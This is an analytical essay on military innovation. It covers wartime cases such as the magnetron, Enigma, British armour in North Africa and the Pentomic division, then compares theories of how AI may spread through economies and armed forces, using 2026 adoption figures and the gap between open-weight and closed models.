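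The cavity magnetron is a more mixed case. It is a hollowed copper block in which electrons circling in a magnetic field give off powerful radio waves. The waves were about ten centimetres long, compared with a metre and a half for earlier British airborne radar, and shorter waves allow a narrow beam from a small aerial. John Randall and Harry Boot got the first powerful one working at the University of Birmingham in February 1940. By early 1943, aircraft with ten-centimetre radar could find a surfaced submarine at night, and the warning receivers on German submarines could not detect it. Germany recovered a magnetron from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam in February 1943, so the monopoly over Germany had lasted three years. Germany did not have a suitable warning receiver until the autumn.

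Soviet engineers had built devices similar to Britain's magnetron in the 1930s, and Japanese researchers had one by 1939, but neither country gained much from them. Britain gave the magnetron to the Americans in September 1940, and a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which grew to about 4,000 people, used it to develop roughly a hundred kinds of radar. German submarine losses rose so steeply in May 1943 that most of the boats left the North Atlantic. It is hard to tell how much radar contributed, because long-range aircraft, small carriers and better-trained escort ships arrived in the same months.

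Exploiting the break into Enigma, the machine German forces used to encipher their radio messages, took the most organisation. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out its wiring at the end of 1932, and Poland passed its methods to Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed machines that searched for each day's settings. Germany never realised during the war how much Britain was reading, so in one sense the monopoly lasted until 1945, but it was fragile. In February 1942 Germany's Atlantic submarines changed to a four-wheel machine, and Bletchley could read almost none of their messages until December.

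About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley by early 1945. For army and air force messages, one section broke the cipher, another translated and interpreted the text, and special units passed the results to commanders under rules that hid the source. An early failure shows why those links mattered. In June 1940, Harry Hinsley, a young analyst at Bletchley, noticed from German radio traffic patterns that large warships seemed to be moving. The Admiralty did not warn the fleet, and two German battleships sank the carrier HMS Glorious. Germany was also reading the Allied convoy code until Britain replaced it in the summer of 1943, so Britain's net advantage at sea was smaller than Enigma's fame suggests.

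Only the atomic bomb comes close to being a case of advantage from invention alone. No amount of reorganising could have replaced the magnetron or the breaking of Enigma, but both were of little use until people had built systems around them. Secrecy also helped a great deal, because Germany could not adapt to something it did not know about, as a force can to a weapon it has seen.

### How reorganising can make a force worse

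Posen and Rosen tried to explain why armed forces change, and mostly assumed that change was good for them. Kendrick Kuo's 2021 conference paper, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, tries to explain when change does harm.

Kuo's account begins with a service whose commitments are growing while its money and manpower shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Giving up commitments and paying for a larger force are both politically difficult, so a new way of fighting that promises more for less looks attractive. Officers who fear that their service can no longer do its job become more open to radical proposals. They read weak evidence generously and start implementing the idea before they have answered its critics. With no spare money, the service funds the new force by cutting the old one. When war comes, it finds that the new force cannot do the job alone and that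 it has lost the skills that used to cover such weaknesses. It then goes back to the older methods, and Kuo treats this return as a sign that the innovation was harmful. A service that faces only growing commitments or only shrinking resources has less reason to gamble and tends to change more gradually.

To test this, Kuo compares the British and German armies, which both built armoured forces between the wars, and follows them through the North African campaign from February 1941 to November 1942. The British should have been winning this campaign, since they began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery. British tanks and artillery were also at least as good as the Germans', though German anti-tank guns were better, and the British had trained in the desert while the Germans had prepared for Europe. Kuo leaves out France in 1940, where British tanks played only a small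 part, and the earlier British victory over the Italians, whose tanks and morale were poor. He uses the German army only as a comparison, because the theory does not predict that milder pressure will produce good innovations.

After 1918 Britain's army had to guard an empire that covered a quarter of the world's land, yet within about two years it shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000. From 1919 the cabinet told the services to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years. To meet these demands with a smaller army, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known British writers on tanks, proposed fast forces made up almost entirely of tanks, which would drive around the enemy and strike at its headquarters and supplies. Fuller reckoned that one such division would be worth four or more ordinary ones, and he thought tanks could police the empire as well.

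The idea did badly in the army's exercises. In 1927 an experimental mechanised force lost a race for high ground to an infantry division that had marched through the night. In 1928 the same infantry division, now with some tanks and armoured cars, fought the armoured force to a stalemate. In 1934 a larger mobile force had three days to break through to the enemy's rear, and its opponents blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The enthusiasts had an explanation each time. Liddell Hart complained that the flags representing anti-tank guns were cheap and easy to wave, while real guns would be too expensive to have everywhere. Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. The last pre-war design for an armoured division had only one infantry battalion, but four later became standard.

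These exercises are a problem for Murray's view that honest testing separates good reorganisations from bad ones. Major General Sir John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the 1928 exercises, said openly that he had planned them to bring out the armoured force's limitations. The test was honest, but the army did not accept the result. German officers were better at accepting unfavourable findings. They decided that Seeckt's plan for a small, professional, highly mobile army rested on exaggerated estimates, and they gave up a scheme for guerrilla war after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. They then fitted tanks into the methods they had used at the end of the First World War. Kuo's account also supports a different reading of Fuller's quarrel with his army. Murray saw Fuller as a reformer who had cut himself off, but Kuo's evidence suggests that the army took too much of his advice.

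In the desert, British tanks repeatedly attacked without infantry or artillery to deal with the German anti-tank guns. Erwin Rommel, the German commander, lured them onto those guns and kept his own tanks for easier targets, such as supply columns. Two British attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded at the end of the year, but the British lost a great many tanks, and in June 1942 Rommel captured the port and advanced into Egypt. The infantry had come to rely on tanks for protection against other tanks. In the third attempt on Tobruk, infantry divisions would not move until the tank battle was under way, and the army had to spread its tanks out to guard them.

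From July 1942, the British Eighth Army began returning to older methods. Its infantry received more anti-tank guns, its artillery fired in concentrated masses, and its tanks waited behind ridges for the Germans to come to them. Before the second battle of El Alamein in October, General Bernard Montgomery spent almost two months rehearsing infantry, artillery and tanks together for an attack much like those of 1918. He told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties in a battle of ten to twelve days. The battle lasted twelve days, and the army lost 13,110 dead, wounded and missing.

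Kuo argues that neither Rommel nor the quality of German troops can explain the recovery, because both were there throughout. But other things changed that summer. Rommel had been reading the American military attaché's detailed reports from Cairo to Washington on British strength and plans. He lost that source at the end of June, just before the first battle of El Alamein. Bletchley then gave the British his plan for the next battle, at Alam Halfa, and helped them sink the ships carrying his fuel. By October, Montgomery had nearly twice as many men and tanks as Rommel, including new American Shermans. So we cannot judge from the recovery how much the older methods were worth by themselves. The defeats are better evidence for Kuo, because the British had the larger force then as well, and commanders on both sides blamed the same fault. Rommel remarked that British armoured divisions, unlike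 his own, consisted of armour throughout.

It is less certain that the mismatch caused the mistake. Justin Magula's dissertation *The Innovation Gamble* (2026), which covers the same two armies among eight cases, emphasises process. It finds that innovations last when an organisation tests the idea rigorously before adopting it everywhere and controls all the fighting methods, equipment and units that have to change together. In all eight cases, the presence or absence of these two conditions matched whether the force kept the change or later rejected it. The two explanations are compatible, since an overstretched army is presumably more likely to cut its testing short.

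The British did not integrate their tanks with anything, but using this to explain their failure makes the interwar lesson true by definition, because a reorganisation then counts as integration only when it works. Adam Grissom, whose review of the field Kuo quotes, found that scholars had done something similar by studying only reforms that made forces more effective. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and reported finding none. A lesson that is true by definition is little help to a general in 1930, who has to choose between an all-tank brigade and a mixed division without knowing how either will do in a war.

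### The Pentomic division

Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, includes an American case that seems to be what Rosen was looking for. The US Army's position in the 1950s was rather like the British army's in the 1920s. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear bombers and cut the army's budget. The army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960, but it still had to defend West Germany and South Korea. It also expected both sides to use atomic weapons on the battlefield. *The Pentomic Transition* describes how, in the Desert Rock V exercises of spring 1953, two brigades attacked towards an objective just west of where an atomic bomb had exploded.

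An infantry division at the time had three regiments, each with three battalions. The Pentomic division replaced these with five "battle groups", each larger than a battalion and smaller than a regiment. They were supposed to scatter so that one atomic bomb could not destroy them all, then come together quickly to attack. According to *The Pentomic Division*, a Time report from the period, staffs were still drawing up the tables of organisation and equipment when the army announced that 18 divisions would change over within two years, following the model of the 101st Airborne.

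The Pentomic design worked poorly. A division commander had to direct five battle groups and the supporting units without any intermediate headquarters, using radios that were inadequate for the distances. Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the Pentomic division?* (2025) calls it so unwieldy that the army soon discarded it. War on the Rocks dates the structure to 1956–62 and adds that army leaders soon saw dependence on nuclear weapons as a disadvantage. The replacement, called ROAD, gave each division three brigade headquarters and let the commander assign battalions to them as needed. The Modern War Institute counts nine major army reorganisations during the Cold War, so dropping one was not extraordinary.

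The Pentomic division never fought, so nobody knows whether it would have lost. The army may have abandoned it partly because the Kennedy administration wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons. A reasonable design can become the wrong one when strategy changes, so a return to older methods is weaker evidence of harm than Kuo's theory implies. Later changes in warfare can also make an abandoned design suitable again. Army Times reports that John Moore, a former British defence official, wants to revive something like the Pentomic structure because drones have forced soldiers in Ukraine to disperse into groups as small as four to six.

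### Were the interwar years a fair sample?

The major powers of the 1930s had roughly similar military technology. France, Germany and Britain could all build tanks, three navies had carriers, and several countries had radar. Access to these machines therefore explains little of the difference in how well those powers performed, though it might still have mattered a great deal to a country without them. A historian who studied only this period would mostly see differences in how forces used their machines, and would conclude that organisation decides nearly everything.

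Working backwards from victories makes the bias worse. Christopher Tuck (2023), who teaches strategic studies at King's College London, observes that people tend to explain a surprising result by contrasting an innovative winner with a conservative loser, and overlook the old methods the winner kept. The German army used more horses in the Second World War, he notes, than the British army did in the First.

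Richard Overy's *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024) points out that catching up with a rival's new weapon has been central to military affairs for millennia. According to Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), catching up was unusually easy in the early twentieth century. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, car factories could switch to making weapons, and Germany, which had no significant aircraft industry, reached the forefront of aviation in three years. By the 2010s, a combat aircraft had about 300,000 components, and the F-35 fighter ran on 5.6 million lines of code. More parts mean more possible faults, and even tiny faults can be serious. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar.

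On this account, a country that wants to copy a weapon needs laboratories, factories and skilled people good enough to make use of what it learns, and civilian industry no longer supplies these. It also needs the original makers' know-how, much of which nobody has written down. This know-how is spread across thousands of engineers, so stealing the plans or hiring one designer gives a country little of it. Even the original makers can lose it. When the United States wanted to refurbish some nuclear warheads, it found that it could no longer make one of the materials, because few records existed and most of the people who knew the process had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

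Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at copying. Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought made all earlier battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany had little experience of building large warships, and its naval chief had held back research on turbines and long-range guns, but Germany matched the design within three to five years. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets. British gunnery improved as the day went on while German gunnery got worse, which Gilli and Gilli attribute to British drill and experience. This fits the suspicion about the interwar cases fairly well, because the effect of training became easy to see once the machines were equal.

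China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went much more slowly, although China had far more help. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including stealth fighter designs. It had the wreck of an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. After some twenty years, its J-20 fighter was in service, but it had old, weak engines and was still inferior to the F-22. Robert Farley, a professor who debated Gilli and Gilli, objected that China was ahead of every country except the United States, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Gilli and Gilli's evidence stops in early 2019, and China has since built hundreds of J-20s and given the fighter better Chinese engines. Even so, catching up took decades, whereas the Soviet Union copied the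 atomic bomb in four years.

If Gilli and Gilli are right, the interwar lesson partly reflects a time when machines spread quickly, and the inventor of a complex weapon can now expect a much longer lead. Much of the literature would then need revising. For example, they quote Horowitz as one of the scholars who think specific military technologies are not hard to copy.

That conclusion is hard to draw because complexity makes weapons harder to use as well as harder to build. Kuo cites work by Chris Demchak and Jon Lindsay on how complex technology can hamper a force in combat, because the organisation needs to know more about its equipment and struggles to manage the extra information. Gilli and Gilli largely agree. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that flying drones in military operations takes communications and other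 support that most countries lack. Andrea Gilli said that how a force uses a technology matters most in war. A state that obtained a perfect copy of the F-22 would still have to train pilots and mechanics, supply spare parts and connect the aircraft to the rest of its forces.

Complexity probably both lengthens the inventor's lead and raises the reward for integrating well. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The selection problem is a good reason not to treat the interwar pattern as a general law, but it does not show that invention now matters more than integration.

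### When the lesson should hold

The exceptions suggest some conditions for the lesson, though these rest on a small number of cases, many of them from a single war.

The interwar lesson holds only if rivals can get a good enough version of the technology before it settles the conflict. They could with tanks, carriers and radar in the 1930s, but not with the atomic bomb in 1945 or, in the case of German submarines, the magnetron in the spring of 1943. The lesson fits stealth fighters poorly because they are so hard to copy. It fits an open-weight AI model much better, since a downloaded copy is as good as the original, provided its new owner has the computers to run it.

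The lesson also holds only if the technology needs many complementary changes. If it works almost as soon as it arrives, everyone who has it will get similar results and good organisation will add little. One bomber group was enough to use the atomic bomb, whereas British radar needed a whole air-defence system. Even when a technology needs many such changes, the lesson fails if the technology is not widely available. Codebreaking at Bletchley needed thousands of people and new links to commanders, but better organisation alone would not have enabled another country to read Enigma.

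Finally, forces need time to experiment before a war, because the first idea about how to use a new machine is often wrong, as the RAF found at Biggin Hill. But time helps only a force that will give up an idea when it fails. A force that does not test its ideas in peacetime has to learn by losing battles. The British army had twelve years between its first mechanised exercises and the outbreak of war, yet British forces in the desert still spent about sixteen months learning this way. They survived the defeats partly because Rommel was too short of fuel and men to reach the Suez Canal.

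## Will AI spread through armed forces as electricity did?

Many writers compare AI with electricity rather than with a weapon because a tank or an aircraft carrier has only a few uses, while an AI model can sort drone footage, write software, plan deliveries and draft orders. Electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, took decades to change factories and armed forces, and some countries gained far more from it than others. If AI follows the same path, its largest military effects will come late and will favour countries whose civilian industries already use it well.

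### Why the first electric motors disappointed

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole shaft had to turn even when only a few machines were working, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors put a large one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. According to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of electricity in warfare, this saved very little energy.

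The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Factories then no longer wasted power turning a shared shaft while some machines stood idle, and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new factory layouts, better machine tools and central power stations, along with people who understood all three. Generators for industry appeared in the 1870s. Electric motors supplied just under 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, and the surge in productivity came only in the 1920s.

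The disappointing motors show why the definition of a general-purpose technology includes complementary changes. A motor in an unchanged factory was only slightly better than a steam engine. The definition also requires both many users and many kinds of use. Nearly every industry uses screws, but they don't qualify because their only use is to fasten things.

### Ding's argument about economic leadership

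Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* applies this idea to rivalry between states. Ding argues that economic leadership went to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, whereas many scholars had attributed it to dominance of new industries. Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) attributes much of the United States' faster growth between 1870 and 1914 to this adaptation. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

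Ding attributes the difference mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning schools and training that give large numbers of ordinary engineers a working knowledge of the technology. Mechanics' institutes did this with night lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities later did it for computers with computer science degrees.

The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly accept this history but doubt how much it explains. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up chiefly because it had far fewer people than the United States. Ding answers that the Japanese challenge was real, since Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 per cent. Kang could have made the same point about 1914, when the United States also had many more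 people than Germany or Britain. But population size does not explain why an economy becomes more productive, which is what Ding set out to explain. Daniel Drezner objects that a government can do little with the theory if people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight and its effects take decades. Ding replies that researchers can spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many different classes of patent mention them.

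Ding argues that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. His 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, splits the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, into those that measure invention and those that measure diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for diffusion. The American averages were 11.9 and 26.9, so the United States also ranked worse for diffusion, but the gap was less than half as large as China's. American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing in 2018. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against 29 in China.

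Nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and much of it concerns older technologies. Because firms often reach AI through the cloud, slow adoption of cloud computing is a reasonable but indirect warning sign that AI adoption may also be slow. Ding's 2024 essay provides some evidence about AI itself. Chinese firms found large models costly to adapt and poor at specialised industrial work, and a government ministry reported a shortage of five million AI workers. Ding also notes that the gap between having AI and using it seriously was not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 per cent of American respondents used ChatGPT every day.

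### What the figures for 2026 show

The Chinese government has since adopted a policy much like the one Ding recommends. In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to pass 70 per cent by 2027. The target for 2030 is 90 per cent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). More than thirty national pilot bases now let firms try out applications before they pay for them.

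The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration, and the official figures show why that is a problem. On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cited the state planning agency as saying that AI's penetration of key industries had passed 80 per cent. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 per cent. Both figures could be right if the planners count an industry as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, but the Xinhua article gives no definition. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks whose measures decide what counts as successful uptake, and this matters in China because the agencies that report progress often have targets to meet.

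Estimates of how many people use AI differ even more. A semi-official Chinese report counted over 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, about half the population, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Microsoft had earlier estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age adults in China and 26.3 per cent in the United States used it, as Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports. Use grew quickly between the two estimates, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Microsoft works from activity on Windows computers, so it can easily miss people who use AI only on a Chinese phone, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's data cover parts of China poorly.

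The American figures are clearer and less flattering than the country's lead in research would suggest. By Microsoft's count, 31.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, which *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* ranks 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 24.6 per cent reported using AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the recent average was 40.7 per cent, as Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. (The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, so older and newer figures are not comparable.)

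KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, asked companies in China and elsewhere the same question and found that 81 per cent of the Chinese companies were using AI agents in their IT departments, against 69 per cent worldwide, according to a second *China Focus* article from Xinhua (2026). Companies that answer a consultancy's survey are probably larger and keener on technology than most, and an IT department is the easiest place to start. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that China is slow to spread AI.

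The figures for 2026 support Ding's general point better than his judgement of China. A country can lead in invention without leading in diffusion, and the clearest example is now the United States, which builds the strongest models but ranks 21st in their use. It is uncertain whether China has closed its own gap between invention and diffusion. Chinese consumers have taken up AI very quickly, but officials still name high costs and scattered uses as obstacles in industry.

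Most of this use is also shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the Census data, finds that 57 per cent of American firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Chinese firms seem to be at a similar stage. In a survey by the recruitment company Zhaopin and Peking University, 59.7 per cent of firms had used "digital employees" to some degree, while 13.4 per cent had added them to the formal headcount and set standards for judging their work. Many firms have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it, much as factories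 at first installed electric motors but kept their shafts and belts.

### Electricity in armed forces

Ding told the senators that his analysis mainly concerned economic growth and applied less to military power, where a focus on invention might be right. In a paper with Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, he makes the stronger claim that general-purpose technologies change armed forces much as they change economies.

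They first argue that the effects are broad. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, field telephones, radio, submarine propulsion and a way to fire a ship's guns together from one central position. Some were minor improvements and none decided a war alone, but together they changed how forces fought. Such effects are also hard to foresee. The most important uses of electricity were in communication, but writers of the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays that would kill whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices and urged the navy to adopt electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

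A technology like electricity also strengthens armed forces indirectly, by making the factories that supply them more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War. Electric power made mass production on this scale possible, but so did money, labour and state direction, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that some economists doubt how much electrification raised productivity outside the United States. Their evidence is weakest here, although the general claim that richer and more efficient economies field stronger forces has wide support.

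The effects are also slow to arrive. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, less because of the equipment than because officers resisted it. Captains had been in sole command at sea, and officers saw radio as a way for officials ashore to give them orders. Overcoming that resistance took a world war, several acts of Congress and presidential orders. Some of Ding and Dafoe's other dates are less persuasive. They count electrically powered machine guns, which the US Army used widely only in the 1960s, as a late adoption of electric firing, but an army without helicopters to carry such guns had little reason to want them.

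Ding and Dafoe apply electricity's schedule to AI. The current wave of research began in the early 2010s, so they think AI's largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. They grant that newer technologies may spread faster than electricity did.

Ding and Dafoe's most original claim, the industrial dependency hypothesis, is that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Civilian uses far outnumber military ones, so most of the money, skill and improvement is outside the armed forces. Fiske complained that the men the Navy had trained in electricity kept leaving for colleges and companies. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, a vice-president of General Electric raised a volunteer corps of electricians and engineers. Without such an industry, an armed force can master one or two applications but cannot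 keep up across all of them. Ding and Dafoe therefore argue that a wide supply of engineers matters more than star researchers for armed forces adopting AI, as Ding argues for whole economies.

### Russia, Britain and the submarine

To test the hypothesis, they compare Russia with Britain before and during the First World War. Russia's armed forces sponsored electrical research, trained scientists, tested equipment and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. Their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle.

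But Russia had no leading electrical companies. It imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and when the war cut off supplies, its own factories could not replace them. At the battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones and a few Morse machines. It lacked the equipment and training to encipher its messages properly, and the Germans learned its marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, built an effective radio network and became very good at intercepting and jamming other countries' signals.

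Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to address the objection that Russia lagged in electrical communications because it was poorer than Britain or because its armed forces were worse at adopting anything new. The submarine arrived in the same years and disrupted naval warfare at least as much, but it had few uses outside war, so it was not a general-purpose technology. Poverty or conservatism should have held Russia back in submarines too, yet it was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical communications. It began the war with eighteen diesel-electric boats, its best classes matched foreign ones, and its submarines operated effectively in the Black Sea.

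The comparison is clever, but submarines are not a clean control. They ran on electric batteries under water, and Russia depended on Germany for their engines, so they shared some of the weakness they are supposed to be free of. Tannenberg was also an army failure, while the submarines belonged to the navy, which may have been the more capable service. The Russian navy recovered a German codebook from a wrecked cruiser in August 1914 and sent a copy to London, where it gave British codebreakers much of their early success. The comparison makes it less likely that general backwardness explains everything, but it cannot show that the electrical industry mattered more than the differences between the two services.

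Chips are a similar weak point for AI. Ding and a co-author found in 2023 that seventeen Chinese language models had used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three had used Chinese ones. Chinese developers have since been adapting their models to domestic chips, which makes sense given Russia's experience. A force that depends on imported chips would be somewhat safer than Russia was, because its existing chips would keep working if imports stopped, but it could not replace its losses or expand.

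### Horowitz and the cost of adoption

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory focuses on the individual armed force rather than the economy around it. In this theory, an innovation's spread depends on the financial intensity and organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity depends on the cost of each unit and whether the technology has commercial uses that bring the price down. Organisational capital is a force's capacity to change itself. A force has more of this capacity if it spends heavily on experiments, is relatively young, and defines its main task broadly, and it needs more when an innovation threatens that task or the standing of its leading officers.

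The two requirements favour different states. Rich and established powers adopt an innovation and pull further ahead when it costs a lot but requires little organisational change. Newcomers can overtake them when it is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation. Carrier warfare demands both money and organisation, so very few countries have managed it, and the Soviet Union failed after decades of trying. Suicide bombing, another case in Horowitz's book, costs almost nothing but requires a militant group to reorganise. Several young groups adopted it, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Basque group ETA, did not.

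*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI and describes two possible futures. In one, commercial research drives military AI. Companies in many countries copy each other, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the technology reaches most armed forces quickly. First-mover advantages then shrink, and the gap between the strongest powers and the rest may narrow. States with similar AI compete through their military training, plans and numbers. In the other future, the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. One example might be software that runs a whole battle at machine speed, and even ordinary image recognition needs protection from an enemy trying to deceive it. Such systems would be hard to copy, so whoever built them first would keep an advantage for longer.

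Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, programs that do a single task, and thought it too early to choose between these futures. Events since then favour the first. The leading models are general, companies build them for civilian customers, and armed forces have adapted them for their own use. But his second future could still come about if the difficult part turns out to be the secret data and software that connect a commercial model to weapons and sensors.

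Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology does not level the balance of power merely because it is commercial. In their view, a force has not electrified if it has only bought one generator. Similarly, downloading an open-weight model gives a force the capability but not the engineers to adapt it to many different jobs.

The two theories differ most clearly about small, rich states with flexible forces and little AI industry. Horowitz names Australia, Canada and many European countries as rich states that often struggle to recruit soldiers, and he would expect some of them to gain if commercial AI spreads quickly. Ding and Dafoe would expect such a state to do well in a few applications, as Russia did with mines, and then fall behind in the rest. Ding and Dafoe see the United States' large supply of AI engineers as a lasting advantage, while Horowitz worries that the country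 will repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the carrier, because the strongest force has the least reason to change. They differ less about China. Horowitz thinks it could gain if its commanders trusted AI to manage battles sooner than American commanders did, while Ding and Dafoe would look first at whether its ordinary firms can use the technology.

Neither theory predicts that a state will gain the advantage just by inventing the technology. The two theories probably also apply to different periods. Horowitz's fits better in the first few years after a model becomes available, when a flexible force can do a lot with one or two good applications. The other fits better over twenty years, because a force then needs constant repairs, improvements and trained recruits in every branch, and it gets most of these from civilian industry. A short war soon after a breakthrough would therefore favour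 the state with the more flexible force, while a long rivalry would favour the one with the stronger civilian industry.

### Is AI faster than electricity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also draw on factory history in *AI as Normal Technology*. They stress that electrification changed hiring, training and how much freedom workers had on the job, and that firms could learn to make these changes only by experiment. They expect AI to spread as fast as people and institutions adapt, which they think is slow, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Much military work would fall into that last category.

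The share of businesses using AI has grown faster than electric motors' share of factory power did, but the two rates measure different things. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, move machinery and perhaps put up a new building, whereas a firm with computers can start using a new model the day it comes out. Microsoft estimates that AI reached 1.2 billion users in under three years. The share of American businesses using AI rose by seven percentage points in eleven months, while electric motors' share of all the power in manufacturing rose by about two and a half points a year between 1899 and 1919. But a business counts as a user if it used AI once in two weeks. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an hour and a half a week, which is about 4 per cent of a forty-hour week. By that measure, which is closer to the one for motors, they were roughly where American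 factories stood in 1899.

A more serious reply is that AI can help with its own adoption, which no motor could. It can write the software that links old databases, turn a manual into a training course and answer a clerk's questions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers of Ding's book, ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its spread. An AI agent that could do a whole job might fit into an existing organisation as a new employee does, so the organisation would not need to be redesigned as factories were for electric motors. If that happens widely, the skill infrastructure Ding describes will matter much less, because the AI will supply the skill. The surveys from early 2026 show little sign of this, but agents have improved a great deal since the period the surveyed executives described.

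Armed forces have obstacles that neither reply removes. US Navy captains objected to radio because it meant taking orders from shore, and they would still have objected if AI had done all the technical work. Staff can adopt a better tool for writing reports without anyone losing rank, but a system that moves decisions about a strike from a colonel to a captain, or makes a pilot's skills less valuable, threatens the people who have to approve it. New software also takes longer to reach secret networks than civilian ones, and a force can rarely test in peacetime what an enemy will do to its AI in war.

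AI will therefore probably spread much faster in some areas of armed forces than in others. Logistics, maintenance, intelligence analysis and software resemble work that companies already do with AI, so Ding and Dafoe's date of around 2050 looks much too late for them. Where AI would change who commands and which careers lead to the top, the fifteen years the US Navy took to integrate radio may be a better guide, unless a war forces the change sooner, as one did with radio.

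## How long is a research lead, and how much of it survives integration?

Armed forces may need years to integrate a new model, so the value of having it first depends on how soon rivals get one as good. At the end of 2026, catching up takes months. Most measurements compare the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with the best open-weight ones. This comparison suits military questions because any state can download an open-weight model. But it only roughly measures the gap between the United States and China, since some open-weight models are American and a Chinese developer may have a better model that it has not released.

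### Three months or seven?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high 93 days earlier, a lead of about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

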